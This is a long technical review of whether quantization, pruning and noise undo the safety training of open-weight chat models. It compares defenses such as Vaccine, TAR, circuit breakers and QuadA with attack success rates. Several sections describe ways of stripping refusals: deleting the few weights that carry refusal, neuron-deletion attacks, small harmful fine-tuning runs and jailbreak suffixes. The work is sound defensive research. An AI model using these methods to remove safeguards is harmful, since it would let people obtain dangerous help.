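Experiments on real models support the distinction between random and chosen directions. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured ASR on 80 harmful requests by searching the responses for refusal phrases. ASR hardly changed near the original weights but rose abruptly past a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the safety basin. The text remained fluent where ASR was high, so broken output alone does not explain the rise.

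They scaled each random change to the size of the layer, so a change of 0.5 is half as long as the layer's weights. They found that larger changes broke models completely. Compression can be measured on roughly the same scale. Suppose a layer's weights follow a normal distribution and the range of ±0.3 spans four standard deviations each way. Rounding to 4 bits with a step of 0.04 then changes the layer by about 15% of its length. Deleting the smallest 20% of the weights changes it by about 7%, and deleting the smallest half by about 27%. All of these changes are well below 50%, though the basin's width varies by model and may be smaller than that.

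The basin did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, its ASR on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. They propose a score for the average safety of the weights surrounding a model, and argue that it predicts how well the model withstands fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B 73.3, and after the same attack Vicuna's ASR was 89.2%. This is weak support for the claim, because the two ASRs differ by only four points, both models had lost nearly all their safety, and Vicuna's ASR was slightly higher to begin with.

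The measured width of a safety basin depends on the directions in which the weights are moved. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin using two random directions, so a model can have a wide basin by this definition and still lose its safety abruptly after a small change in another direction. *LoX* (2025) plotted ASR around a safety-trained Llama-2-7B along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and found the model in a narrow valley that harmless fine-tuning could move it out of. LoX then pushes the weights further along the direction of safety training, into a flatter zone. The zone is flat in the plotted plane, but the plot doesn't show how wide it is in the directions that rounding moves the weights.

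Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on three models. Random directions gave a basin, while the worst direction, found by repeated gradient steps, destroyed every ability within a very short distance. Fine-tuning on a harmful dataset quickly removed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals but left its math, coding and general knowledge intact. The basin also grew with model size and was nearly twice as wide for Qwen2.5-32B as for Qwen2.5-7B. If that pattern is general, larger models should tolerate compression better whether or not anyone has hardened them.

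The estimate of the basin's width is uncertain, which affects the conclusion about 4-bit rounding. The main calculation uses noise of 0.003 per weight, a distance of 251 for 7 billion weights. An appendix also gives 0.01 and 0.03, or distances of 837 and 2,510, but these are hard to reconcile with the coding score that fell to zero at 0.006. If 251 is right, 8-bit rounding, at a distance of 57, is well inside the basin, while 4-bit rounding is close to the edge with a step of 0.01 and far outside it with a step of 0.04.

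Even inside the basin, random changes may do damage that doesn't show up in refusal counts. A model can become less confident in its refusals without yet changing its answers, so counting refusals makes the landscape look flatter than it is. Chen and colleagues found a smooth slope when they measured probabilities instead. A compressed model could therefore keep its ASR and still be easier to push out of the basin later. The basin is also not always wide enough to make ordinary compression safe. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that both quantization and random weight noise raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model with the highest score in Peng and colleagues' ranking.

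Tolerance of random noise does imply some tolerance of fine-tuning, but only over tiny distances. Chen and colleagues adapt a known theorem about models whose weights carry random noise of size σ. If such a noisy model has an average safety score of p, then after the weights move a given distance its score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 after a move of only 0.0038. At 0.071, the distance of the short harmful run, the guarantee is practically zero. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after the Alpaca run, σ would have to be about 2.5, several times larger than the weights themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

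### Resistance that depends on training dynamics

Fine-tuning can also fail because gradient steps work badly on a model, even if its safe and unsafe weights are close together. The instability at the start of fine-tuning a TAR model may be one example. This kind of resistance shouldn't help against rounding or pruning, which don't use gradient steps.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's resistance to fine-tuning can change while its behavior stays the same. In an attention layer, the model multiplies query vectors by key vectors to decide which earlier tokens matter. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every product the same, so the model's answers do not change. But measured on the original scale, each step of gradient descent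 now changes the query weights 1/α² times as much and the key weights α² times as much. With α = 8, those factors are 1/64 and 64.

They tested this on two models with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without hazardous biology. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biosecurity questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model with α = 8 raised its accuracy to 69.3%, which erased its apparent resistance. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction raised the median number of steps it needed to reach 60% accuracy from 125 to 225, compared with 150 for the filtered model. In a much smaller model from which the researchers had removed an ability, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover it from 280 to 25, though they ran that comparison only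 once.

If a quantizer sets its rounding step from the range of the weights, multiplying all the query weights by 8 also multiplies the range, the step and every level by 8. Each weight then rounds to 8 times its previous rounded value, and the key weights cancel the factor as before. The original and rescaled models therefore give the same answers after quantization, even if one takes ten times as many steps to fine-tune.

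Whether rescaling affects pruning depends on the method. Wanda ranks weights separately for each output, so rescaling doesn't alter its choices. Magnitude pruning with one threshold for the whole model would delete many more of the key weights, because rescaling makes them 8 times smaller. A change that speeds up or slows down fine-tuning could therefore make the model much less robust to magnitude pruning.

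The experiments concern filtered data and removed abilities, and it is unknown whether the refusals of TAR or Booster depend on scaling in this way. The experiments still weaken the flatness argument, because rescaling changes how steep the loss is in each direction without changing the model's answers. A model's measured flatness can therefore vary while its behavior after rounding stays the same. Peng and colleagues partly avoid this by scaling their random changes to each layer.

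### Whether rounding undoes small edits

A common claim is that rounding the weights restores the model as it was before hardening, because the changes from hardening are too small to survive. A weight change of 0.001 is a reasonable test case, since it is about 8% of the largest change that RepNoise's training settings allow.

With a 4-bit step of 0.04, the edit pushes a weight over a rounding boundary in 0.001 / 0.04 = 2.5% of cases, if weights are spread evenly between the levels. The other 97.5% of weights round to the same value as before. With 8 bits, about 42% of the weights change level. This is the true part of the claim. But each weight that does change jumps by a whole step, so the average change in 4 bits is

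2.5% × 0.04 = 0.001

which is exactly the size of the edit. Rounding preserves the edit on average and adds noise to it.

Rounding noise can still hide the edit if the edit's parts don't push an output in the same direction. Suppose an output depends on 4,096 inputs of size 1, and each weight is edited by 0.001. If every edit pushes the output the same way, together they shift it by about 4.1. Rounding adds noise of only about 0.4, so the edit survives almost intact. If the edits push in random directions, their combined shift is only about 0.06, much smaller than the noise. Hardening should therefore survive rounding if it works through a consistent pattern across many weights, but may not if it relies on tiny, scattered adjustments. Circuit breakers, which make low-rank changes, seem more likely to produce a consistent pattern.

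The distances also contradict the claim. If every one of 7 billion weights changes by 0.001, the hardened model is about 84 away from the old one. Rounding both to 4 bits increases that distance to about 529, because 175 million weights now differ by a full step. The rounded hardened model is also slightly farther from the old unrounded model (about 970) than from its own unrounded version (about 966).

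Rounding can erase an edit when the old weights already sit on the quantizer's levels, for instance because the developer started from a model that had once been quantized. Any weight change smaller than half a step (0.02 here) then rounds back to the original value. In other cases, a return of old behavior after rounding doesn't prove that the old weights came back. Some unlearned models recover knowledge after 4-bit quantization, but rounding noise alone could cause this if it disrupts a delicate edit more than the well-established knowledge that edit suppresses.

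Pruning a weight also removes any edit made to it. Pruning 20% of the weights removes about a fifth of an edit spread evenly across the model, along with a fifth of the old model's weights. Magnitude pruning removes more of the edit if the edit is concentrated on small weights.

### Predictions for each defense

The table shows how these arguments predict compression will change a hardened model's ASR, relative to the change in an ordinary model compressed the same way. All entries are inferences.

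| Defense | Change simulated in training | Main consideration | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, T-Vaccine | Worst small shift in activations, measured on safe answers | Rounding also shifts activations, but by more than ρ at 4 bits | Possibly a smaller rise at 8 bits, little difference at 4 bits |
| Booster | One weight step of length 0.1 toward harmful answers | Harmful answers start out fairly probable, and the step is tiny | No benefit, and possibly a larger rise |
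| RepNoise | None | Edits should survive rounding on average, but training adds no tolerance to noise | About the same rise |
| TAR | Fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps | The attacks are directed, and part of the resistance may come from training dynamics | About the same rise |
| Circuit breakers | None | Disrupted activations could still block harmful text if rounding weakens refusal | Possibly a smaller rise, if the disruption itself survives |

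## Experiments with quantization and weight noise on models given extra safety training

No published experiment seems to have quantized a model hardened with Vaccine, Booster, TAR or circuit breakers. Preprint searches in late 2026 that paired each name with quantization found none. The searches did not cover RepNoise, but its developers did not quantize their hardened model either. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, which merged Vaccine and Booster into one training procedure in September 2026, tested the resulting model only after fine-tuning it on partly harmful data.

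The available evidence is less direct. Researchers have measured how much quantization reduces refusals in ordinary models, whether more safety training limits that reduction, and how well models trained with perturbations withstand random noise. One of the noise experiments includes Vaccine.

### Refusal loss in ordinary quantized models

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six open models with up to about 7 billion weights. Eleven were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. Most of the rest used GGUF, a format common in software for running models locally, at precisions down to about 2 bits per weight.

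The largest losses came with AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of the 11 versions, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and Mistral-7B lost 16 and 12. GGUF did much less damage. No GGUF version with 4 or more bits changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as judged by a language model, although one of the six 4-bit versions failed the study's wider safety check. At 2 bits the change reached 16 points. Bit width alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model's refusal rate will fall.

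Rounding may not explain all of these losses. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B both scored more than 8 points higher on text quality than the baseline. Rounding does not normally improve a model, so differences in software or prompt formatting may have contributed to both the gains and the losses.

Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models. Kuo and colleagues' weight edit suppresses the direction in the activations associated with refusal. In every quantized version, this direction stayed almost the same as in the 16-bit model, with a cosine above 0.97, even where refusals had collapsed. Quantization seems to weaken refusal without changing this direction much, so training a model to resist the edit may not help it resist quantization.

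### Extra safety training and zeroth-order refinement

*Aligned but Fragile* (May 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to answer this report's question. The researchers gave extra safety training to two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and compared them with the originals before and after quantization. They also tested a refinement step meant to make the new safety behavior more stable.

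The refinement uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from the loss alone. It shifts all the weights w by a small random amount, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

estimate = [ f(w + βv) − f(w − βv) ] / 2β × v

Here f is the loss on safety data, v contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution, and β sets the size of the shift. If β is 0.001 and the losses at weights shifted by +βv and −βv are 2.004 and 2.001, the estimate is 0.003 / 0.002 = 1.5 times v. The update then moves the weights in the direction of −v, where the loss was lower.

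Averaged over many random shifts, this estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over a cloud of points around the current weights. In the quadratic landscape used earlier, noise of size β on every weight raises the loss on average by

½β² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

Lowering the smoothed loss reduces both the loss and its total curvature. This method is better suited to undirected changes such as rounding than Vaccine and Booster, which train against a single damaging direction.

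The largest simulated shifts are also about the size of 4-bit rounding errors. The researchers tried β values from 0.0001 to 0.003, and a 4-bit step of 0.01 produces a typical rounding error of about 0.0029.

The full procedure has three stages:

1. Train the chat model for 100 ordinary gradient steps on 800 safety examples. The examples come from the data that Zou and colleagues built for circuit breakers, but the training is standard supervised training, without their rerouting loss.
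2. Score each layer by how much the safety loss rises when only that layer receives random noise, plus a weighted term for how much it rises when only that layer is quantized. Select the layers with the highest scores, which in Llama-3 were layers 12, 24, 29 and 31.
3. Run ten zeroth-order steps that shift and update only the selected layers.

Refinement took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary training, and used less than a third of the memory. The researchers use it only at the end because their convergence proof allows only smaller steps as the number of weights grows, which makes refinement too slow to replace gradient training. They also prove that one refinement step lowers the average rise in loss under random noise. This proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, which 100 steps probably do not achieve,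 and it does not cover quantization.

### Results on Llama-3

The researchers measured ASR on HarmBench requests in three ways, using HarmBench's own classifier, Llama Guard 3 (a moderation model from Meta) and a search for stock refusal phrases. The table gives the HarmBench classifier's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the increase over full precision in brackets.

| Change to the model | Original | After 100 steps of safety training | After refinement |
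|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% (+10.3) | 9.0% (+2.3) | 9.0% (+2.0) |
| W4A4 | 25.7% (+15.0) | 14.7% (+8.0) | 12.3% (+5.3) |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% (+6.0) | 12.0% (+5.3) | 10.7% (+3.7) |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 20.3% (+9.7) | 15.3% (+8.7) | 13.7% (+6.7) |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% (+15.0) | 21.1% (+14.4) | 19.9% (+12.9) |

Ordinary safety training brought most of the benefit under quantization. At W4A16, the rise was 2.3 points for the model with 100 extra steps and 10.3 points for the comparison model, a gap of 8.0 points. Refinement widened the gap only to 8.3 points. At W4A4, ordinary training accounts for 7.0 points of the 9.7-point gap. A developer could therefore get much of this protection without a method designed for robustness.

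Refinement contributes more by the other two measures. With Llama Guard, ordinary training accounts for 7.3 of 8.3 points at W4A16 but only 9.3 of 16.7 at W4A4. With the phrase search, the least reliable of the three measures, ordinary training accounts for 3.2 of 7.2 points at W4A16 and 3.7 of 8.3 at W4A4.

The test also appears to be small, since its scores move in steps of about a third of a point, which suggests about 300 requests. At that size, the difference between two rises has a 95% margin of error of up to about 7 points. The 8.0-point benefit from ordinary training is therefore probably real, but refinement's additional 0.3 and 2.7 points could easily be chance.

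Results for other versions of the refinement add to this doubt. The researchers also tried refining the whole network, and refining layers chosen with scores from two pruning methods, SNIP and Wanda. At W4A16, ASR was 6.7% for the whole network, 11.3% for the SNIP layers and 13.7% for the Wanda layers, compared with 9.0% for no refinement. Yet all of these models had an ASR of 6.7% or 7.0% at full precision and nearly identical perplexity. The choice of layers may matter a great deal, but it is at least as likely that any slight change to the weights moves quantized ASR by several points, and that the best version was partly lucky.

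One control does favor refinement. Ten steps of refinement gave a lower average ASR under perturbation than ten more steps of ordinary training, so the gain does not come simply from training longer.

Extra safety training helped less against noise than against 4-bit weights. The activation noise was random, and its size was proportional to α and to the natural spread of the activations. By the HarmBench classifier, 100 steps of training reduced the rise in harmful responses by only 1.0 point under activation noise at α = 0.08, 0.6 points at α = 0.10, and 0.7 points under weight noise. The trained model ended up safer mainly because its rate of harmful responses was already 4 points lower before noise was added. The reductions were larger by Llama Guard, including 9.0 points under weight noise, so the two classifiers give conflicting evidence on whether the training made refusals more stable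 or only more frequent.

The extra safety training reduced the model's general performance. It raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4, more than 4-bit quantization alone did (to 9.0), and lowered average accuracy on 11 general tasks from 67.8% to 66.5%.

### Results on Qwen2

Qwen2-7B-Instruct did not follow this pattern. Quantizing the original model to 4 bits did not make it less safe, so the extra safety training had no loss of safety to prevent. ASR fell from 29.7% to 27.7% in the original model and from 11.0% to 8.7% in the model with extra safety training.

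Under weight noise, the model with extra safety training lost more safety than the original. At σ = 2, ASR as judged by Llama Guard rose from 30.7% to 39.0% for the original model and from 9.3% to 25.2% for the trained one, so the trained model's increase was 7.6 points larger. The difference was 11.0 points with the phrase search and 5.3 with the HarmBench classifier. The trained model was still safer, but its new refusals were more fragile than the old ones. The same training on the same data therefore made one model more stable under 4-bit rounding and another less stable under random noise.

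Qwen2 also shows that ASR can be misleading when compression destroys a model. At W4A4 its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, which means it was producing nonsense. Its ASR was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard and 100% according to the phrase search.

The study did not fine-tune any model on harmful data after the safety training, and it cites Vaccine and RepNoise without testing them. Its results show that a training procedure can affect how well safety survives quantization, but not whether the same procedure protects against harmful fine-tuning. Other researchers have used zeroth-order steps to make unlearning harder to reverse.

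### Training with noise in the activations

Vaccine perturbs activations, so the most similar defense against compression is one that also perturbs them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied techniques that speed up a model by computing its activations less exactly. They kept the weights at 16 bits, which separates the effect of approximating activations from that of rounding weights.

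They tested three kinds of approximation. The first replaces the model's nonlinear functions with polynomials, as some systems that process encrypted text do, because polynomials are easier to compute under encryption. Sparsification sets near-zero activations to exactly zero as the model runs, so that the model can skip the corresponding weights. Activation quantization stores the activations in 8 or 4 bits. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

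| Approximation | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| Smallest 10% of activations set to zero | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| 8-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| 4-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| Polynomial functions (BOLT) | 15.81 | 35.8% |

Setting a quarter of the activations to zero barely changed perplexity but raised ASR by almost 29 points. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise of increasing size to ten chat models, ASR climbed while perplexity stayed fairly low, then fell once the noise was large enough to make the output meaningless. Peak ASR ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the model and where they added the noise.

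These figures probably overstate the loss in normal use, because Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same generic instruction template instead of the chat format its developer had used in safety training. Most models still refused nearly everything with this template before noise was added, but the template may have made their refusals easier for noise to disrupt.

Their defense, QuadA, works as follows:

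1. Find the noise level at which a model's ASR peaks.
2. Find the layers where noise does the most harm to refusal. These were always near the input, such as the first four layers of the Llama models.
3. Train the model with direct preference optimization on about 74,000 examples, adding noise of that size to those layers. The model learns to prefer the safe answer even when its early activations are wrong.
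4. Add a term that rewards similar activations for different harmful requests. Noise had scattered these activations into the region that harmless requests occupy, and the term keeps them together.

The comparison model received the same preference training on the same data, but without the noise. Before approximation, both versions of Llama-3.1 refused every plain request. Under noise, the attack success rate (ASR) was 61.8% for the model trained without it and 0.2% for the QuadA model, so ASR rose about 62 points less for the QuadA model. Across all ten models, ASR was between 36% and 81% without noise in training and at most about 1% with it.

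This is the clearest case of a training method protecting refusals against a disturbance that is not an attack, because the two versions started at the same level and differed only in the method. It also supports the activation-noise results for Llama-3 in *Aligned but Fragile*, at least as the HarmBench classifier scored them. The original Llama-3.1's ASR reached as high as 69.2% under noise, so a full round of additional safety training without noise lowered it by only a few points.

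The test favored QuadA because Zhang and colleagues trained each model on the noise level that had harmed it most. When the training noise was 10% larger, ASR fell by only a quarter to a half. If such a small mismatch weakens the defense that much, it would be hard to rely on when the user's choice of quantizer isn't known in advance. Yet their plots show the QuadA models staying safe over a wide range of noise levels, and it is hard to see how both results can be right.

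### How close QuadA is to Vaccine

QuadA and Vaccine have the same basic design but differ in what they simulate:

| | Vaccine | QuadA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the disturbance | The one that most raises the loss on safe answers | Random |
| Where it applies | Attention outputs in every layer | Feed-forward blocks in the first few layers |
| Size | A total budget ρ, set by hand | Measured separately for each model |
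| Training data | Safe answers only | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers |
| What the developers tested | Harmful fine-tuning | Activation noise and jailbreaks |

In Vaccine's original experiments, random noise protected less well than the gradient-based perturbation and reduced accuracy more. QuadA's results suggest that how well random noise protects depends on the threat. Approximation errors are close to random, with a bell-shaped or sharply peaked distribution around zero, and training on random noise was enough to withstand them. Fine-tuning pushes activations in a consistent direction, which random noise seldom reproduces. QuadA's success is therefore some reason to expect that training on perturbed activations can protect refusals under quantization, but it is little evidence about whether Vaccine's particular perturbation would.

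Choosing which layers to protect may be another obstacle. QuadA disturbs only the first few layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that disturbing every layer raised perplexity without making the model safer. The T-Vaccine paper also concluded that the last ten layers of Llama-2-7B matter little for safety. But *Aligned but Fragile* scored the layers of Llama-3 by their sensitivity to weight noise and quantization, and three of the top four were among the last ten. Which layers need protecting may depend on the model and on whether the error enters through the weights or the activations.

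QuadA's protection carried over to prompts designed to defeat refusals. On Llama-3.1, a gradient search for a harmful suffix succeeded 34.9% of the time against the model trained without noise and never against the QuadA model. A jailbreak that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded 58.4% of the time against the model trained without noise and 0.2% against the QuadA model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such prompts work by shifting the activations much as approximation does. They did not test QuadA against harmful fine-tuning or quantization of the weights.

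### Vaccine under random weight changes

Of the named defenses, only Vaccine appears in a test that resembles compression. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, which repairs a model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA for one pass over the benign Dolly data and counted harmful answers to 382 AdvBench requests.

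| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 16.7% |

Vaccine lowered the rate by 4 to 5 points on every model, a small benefit against accidental damage that is in line with its results on harmful data. Its effect on ability was less consistent. After fine-tuning, the Vaccine version of Llama-3.1 scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 72.4% for the undefended version, but the Vaccine version of Qwen2.5 scored 74.3%, compared with 60.2% for the undefended version.

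They then moved the weights of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models in random directions and calculated Peng and colleagues' safety-basin score, where higher is better. Plain fine-tuning scored 21.1 and Vaccine 28.8. SaLoRA, which fine-tunes while keeping new features separate from those linked to safety, scored 32.1, and the repair method scored 56.1.

Vaccine's 7.7-point advantage is weak evidence that it would help under quantization. The Vaccine model already gave 5.4 points fewer harmful answers before its weights were changed, which may explain much of the gap. A low starting rate doesn't always last, since SaLoRA had cut harmful answers to 3.4% and still scored only slightly better than Vaccine. The score also covers changes of up to half the length of each layer's weights, while the earlier estimate for 4-bit rounding was about 15%. Vaccine's advantage could therefore come entirely from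 changes larger than rounding would cause.

These experiments also differ from ordinary compression because Bach and colleagues perturbed models that they had already fine-tuned. They did not report a score for a Vaccine model straight after its safety training. Someone who downloads a hardened model and quantizes it without fine-tuning it first would start with more of its safety intact.

The repair method scored highest although it never simulates noise. It raises the loss on harmful content while trying not to disturb what the model learned in fine-tuning, using the update

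change in weights = H⁻¹ × g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H describes how sharply the loss on ordinary data curves in each direction. If two directions raise the harmful loss equally but ordinary loss has a curvature of 100 in one and 1 in the other, the update moves 0.01 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. Harmful answers fell to 1.5% on Qwen2.5, which is a 23-point head start over plain fine-tuning, but the method's score was 35 points higher, so a better starting point probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Because it runs after fine-tuning, the developer of an open-weight model cannot apply it on behalf of users.

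## Experiments with pruning

Researchers have pruned models hardened with RepNoise, TAR and circuit breakers. Preprint searches in late 2026 found no pruning tests of Vaccine, T-Vaccine or Booster, but the searches were not exhaustive. Researchers have also pruned models without these defenses, either to remove refusal on purpose or to make the models smaller.

### Pruning models hardened with RepNoise, TAR and circuit breakers

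In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack was Wanda pruning, which deleted 15% of the weights with no further training. The others were five kinds of adversarial prompt, two attacks on the activations and three kinds of fine-tuning.

Most of the experiments concern unlearning. Che and colleagues used eight methods, including RepNoise, TAR and circuit breakers, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model per method. They also included a TAR model released by that method's developers, for a total of 65 models. The table shows the accuracy of each method's best version on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

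| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Pruning is one of the attacks included in the last column, so it recovered at most 8 points of accuracy from the TAR model. That model had lost most of its fluency, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 7.8 for the original, so it may have had little knowledge left to recover. The upper limits for RepNoise and circuit breakers reveal almost nothing about pruning, because those limits probably come from fine-tuning attacks.

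Che and colleagues compared which attacks succeeded against which of 65 models. Pruning tended to succeed against the same models as fine-tuning on harmless text and prompt attacks that use no gradients, while the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning showed a different pattern from all the other attacks. How well a model withstood pruning was therefore a poor guide to how well it withstood harmful fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence that the two kinds of robustness vary separately, but it comes from one base model, and most of the 65 models are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs.

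Che and colleagues also attacked nine refusal-trained or uncensored versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the original, a circuit-breaker model and a TAR model. Every safety-trained version was vulnerable to some form of tampering. Because the original was included, the experiment could show whether pruning increases harmful compliance less in the defended models than in the original, but Che and colleagues used it to compare attacks rather than to find which defense best preserves refusal under pruning. Their pruning may also have weakened refusal more than a normal user's would. According to their description of the data, every attack on the refusal models except harmless fine-tuning used examples of compliance with harmful requests. If Wanda's calibration text came from the same examples, Wanda would have tended to keep the weights that are active when a model complies.

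### The weights that carry refusal

Refusal in Llama-2 seems to depend on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama-2-7B-chat contributes to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. They then deleted the weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks.

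Wei and colleagues raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from 0% to over 90% by deleting less than 3% of the model's weights. Deleting less than 1% was enough when the requests came with adversarial suffixes or manipulated sampling. The model's average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 38%, so the model may have lost up to two fifths of its margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues judged success by keyword matching, so some of the answers they counted as successful may have been useless.

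Many weights matter for both refusal and ordinary tasks. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights most important for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also need, the model again stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing.

These results support the concern that pruning guided by ordinary text could accidentally weaken refusal. However, deleting 20% of a model's weights without regard to refusal would remove only about a fifth of the critical ones, and Wei and colleagues do not test whether that loss is enough to weaken refusal.

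### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If harmful fine-tuning worked by overwriting this small set of weights, a developer could stop it by freezing them. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that matter most for refusal and fine-tuning the rest of Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
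|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 10% of the weights during fine-tuning made no difference, although deleting less than a third as many destroys refusal. Freezing two thirds of the weights helped only against the smallest fine-tuning run.

Pruning and fine-tuning therefore seem to defeat refusal in different ways. Pruning deletes the weights that refusal depends on, while fine-tuning can leave those weights unchanged and make the model comply by changing others. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, though they did not look for such pathways directly. A defense could make the critical weights harder to remove without making the model harder to fine-tune, and a defense against fine-tuning could leave refusal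 concentrated in a few weights that pruning might delete.

Wei and colleagues also argue that the small size of the critical region may explain why fine-tuning breaks safety so easily, which would give both weaknesses a common cause. The freezing experiment is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, but a looser connection is still possible, since a mechanism that occupies few weights may be easier to bypass. The experiment covers one model, and the researchers never pruned a model hardened against fine-tuning.

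### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to make refusal depend less on a few neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. Their method, ABS-Align, switches off a model's safety-critical neurons in stages while training it to keep refusing, then restores them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, two published methods for finding and deleting safety-critical neurons, produced StrongREJECT scores of 0.81 and 0.84 before ABS-Align and 0.11 and 0.03 after it. The improvement was smaller on some other models, such as Qwen-3-4B, whose score under NeuroStrike fell from 0.89 to 0.44.

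Some of the protection came from the extra safety training. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons switched off cut the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, while the full method cut it to 0.23. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko treat adversarial fine-tuning as outside the method's scope and do not test it in their robustness experiments. ABS-Align therefore shows that training can protect refusal against deletion, but not whether the same training protects it against fine-tuning.

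They also tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The circuit-breaker model scored 0.16 under TwinBreak, far below the original's 0.81, but 0.79 under NeuroStrike, almost the same as the original's 0.84. The original model already refused most direct requests in Zou and colleagues' tests, so a difference in refusals before deletion probably explains little of the TwinBreak gap. Resistance to one kind of deletion evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another, or to fine-tuning, since circuit breakers failed TAR's fine-tuning test. Both deletion methods search for the neurons that matter most for safety, so these scores are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary pruning would do.

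### Pruning that does not target safety

Moderate pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used the pruning method Wanda to delete 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three chat models with 7 billion weights. They put 225 harmful tasks into each of ten jailbreak templates and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to judge the answers.

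Llama-2-7B-chat, the safest of the three models before pruning, gained the most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. The best results came at 20% sparsity, and at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral, the least safe, hardly at all. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps a model in proportion to its existing safety, but three models are too few to establish that. If they are right, hardened models might do well under light pruning, because they start out refusing more.

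Loss of ability does not seem to explain Llama-2's gain in safety. At 20% sparsity, its accuracy fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU and from 19.7% to 18.2% on GSM8K. The judge also counted incomplete and incorrect answers as successful jailbreaks, so a failed attempt to answer would not have made the model look safer. Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning acts as a regularizer, making the model less easily distracted by the story around a harmful request. Attention from the words of the harmful task to one another was strongest at 20% sparsity, where refusals also peaked, but this is only a correlation.

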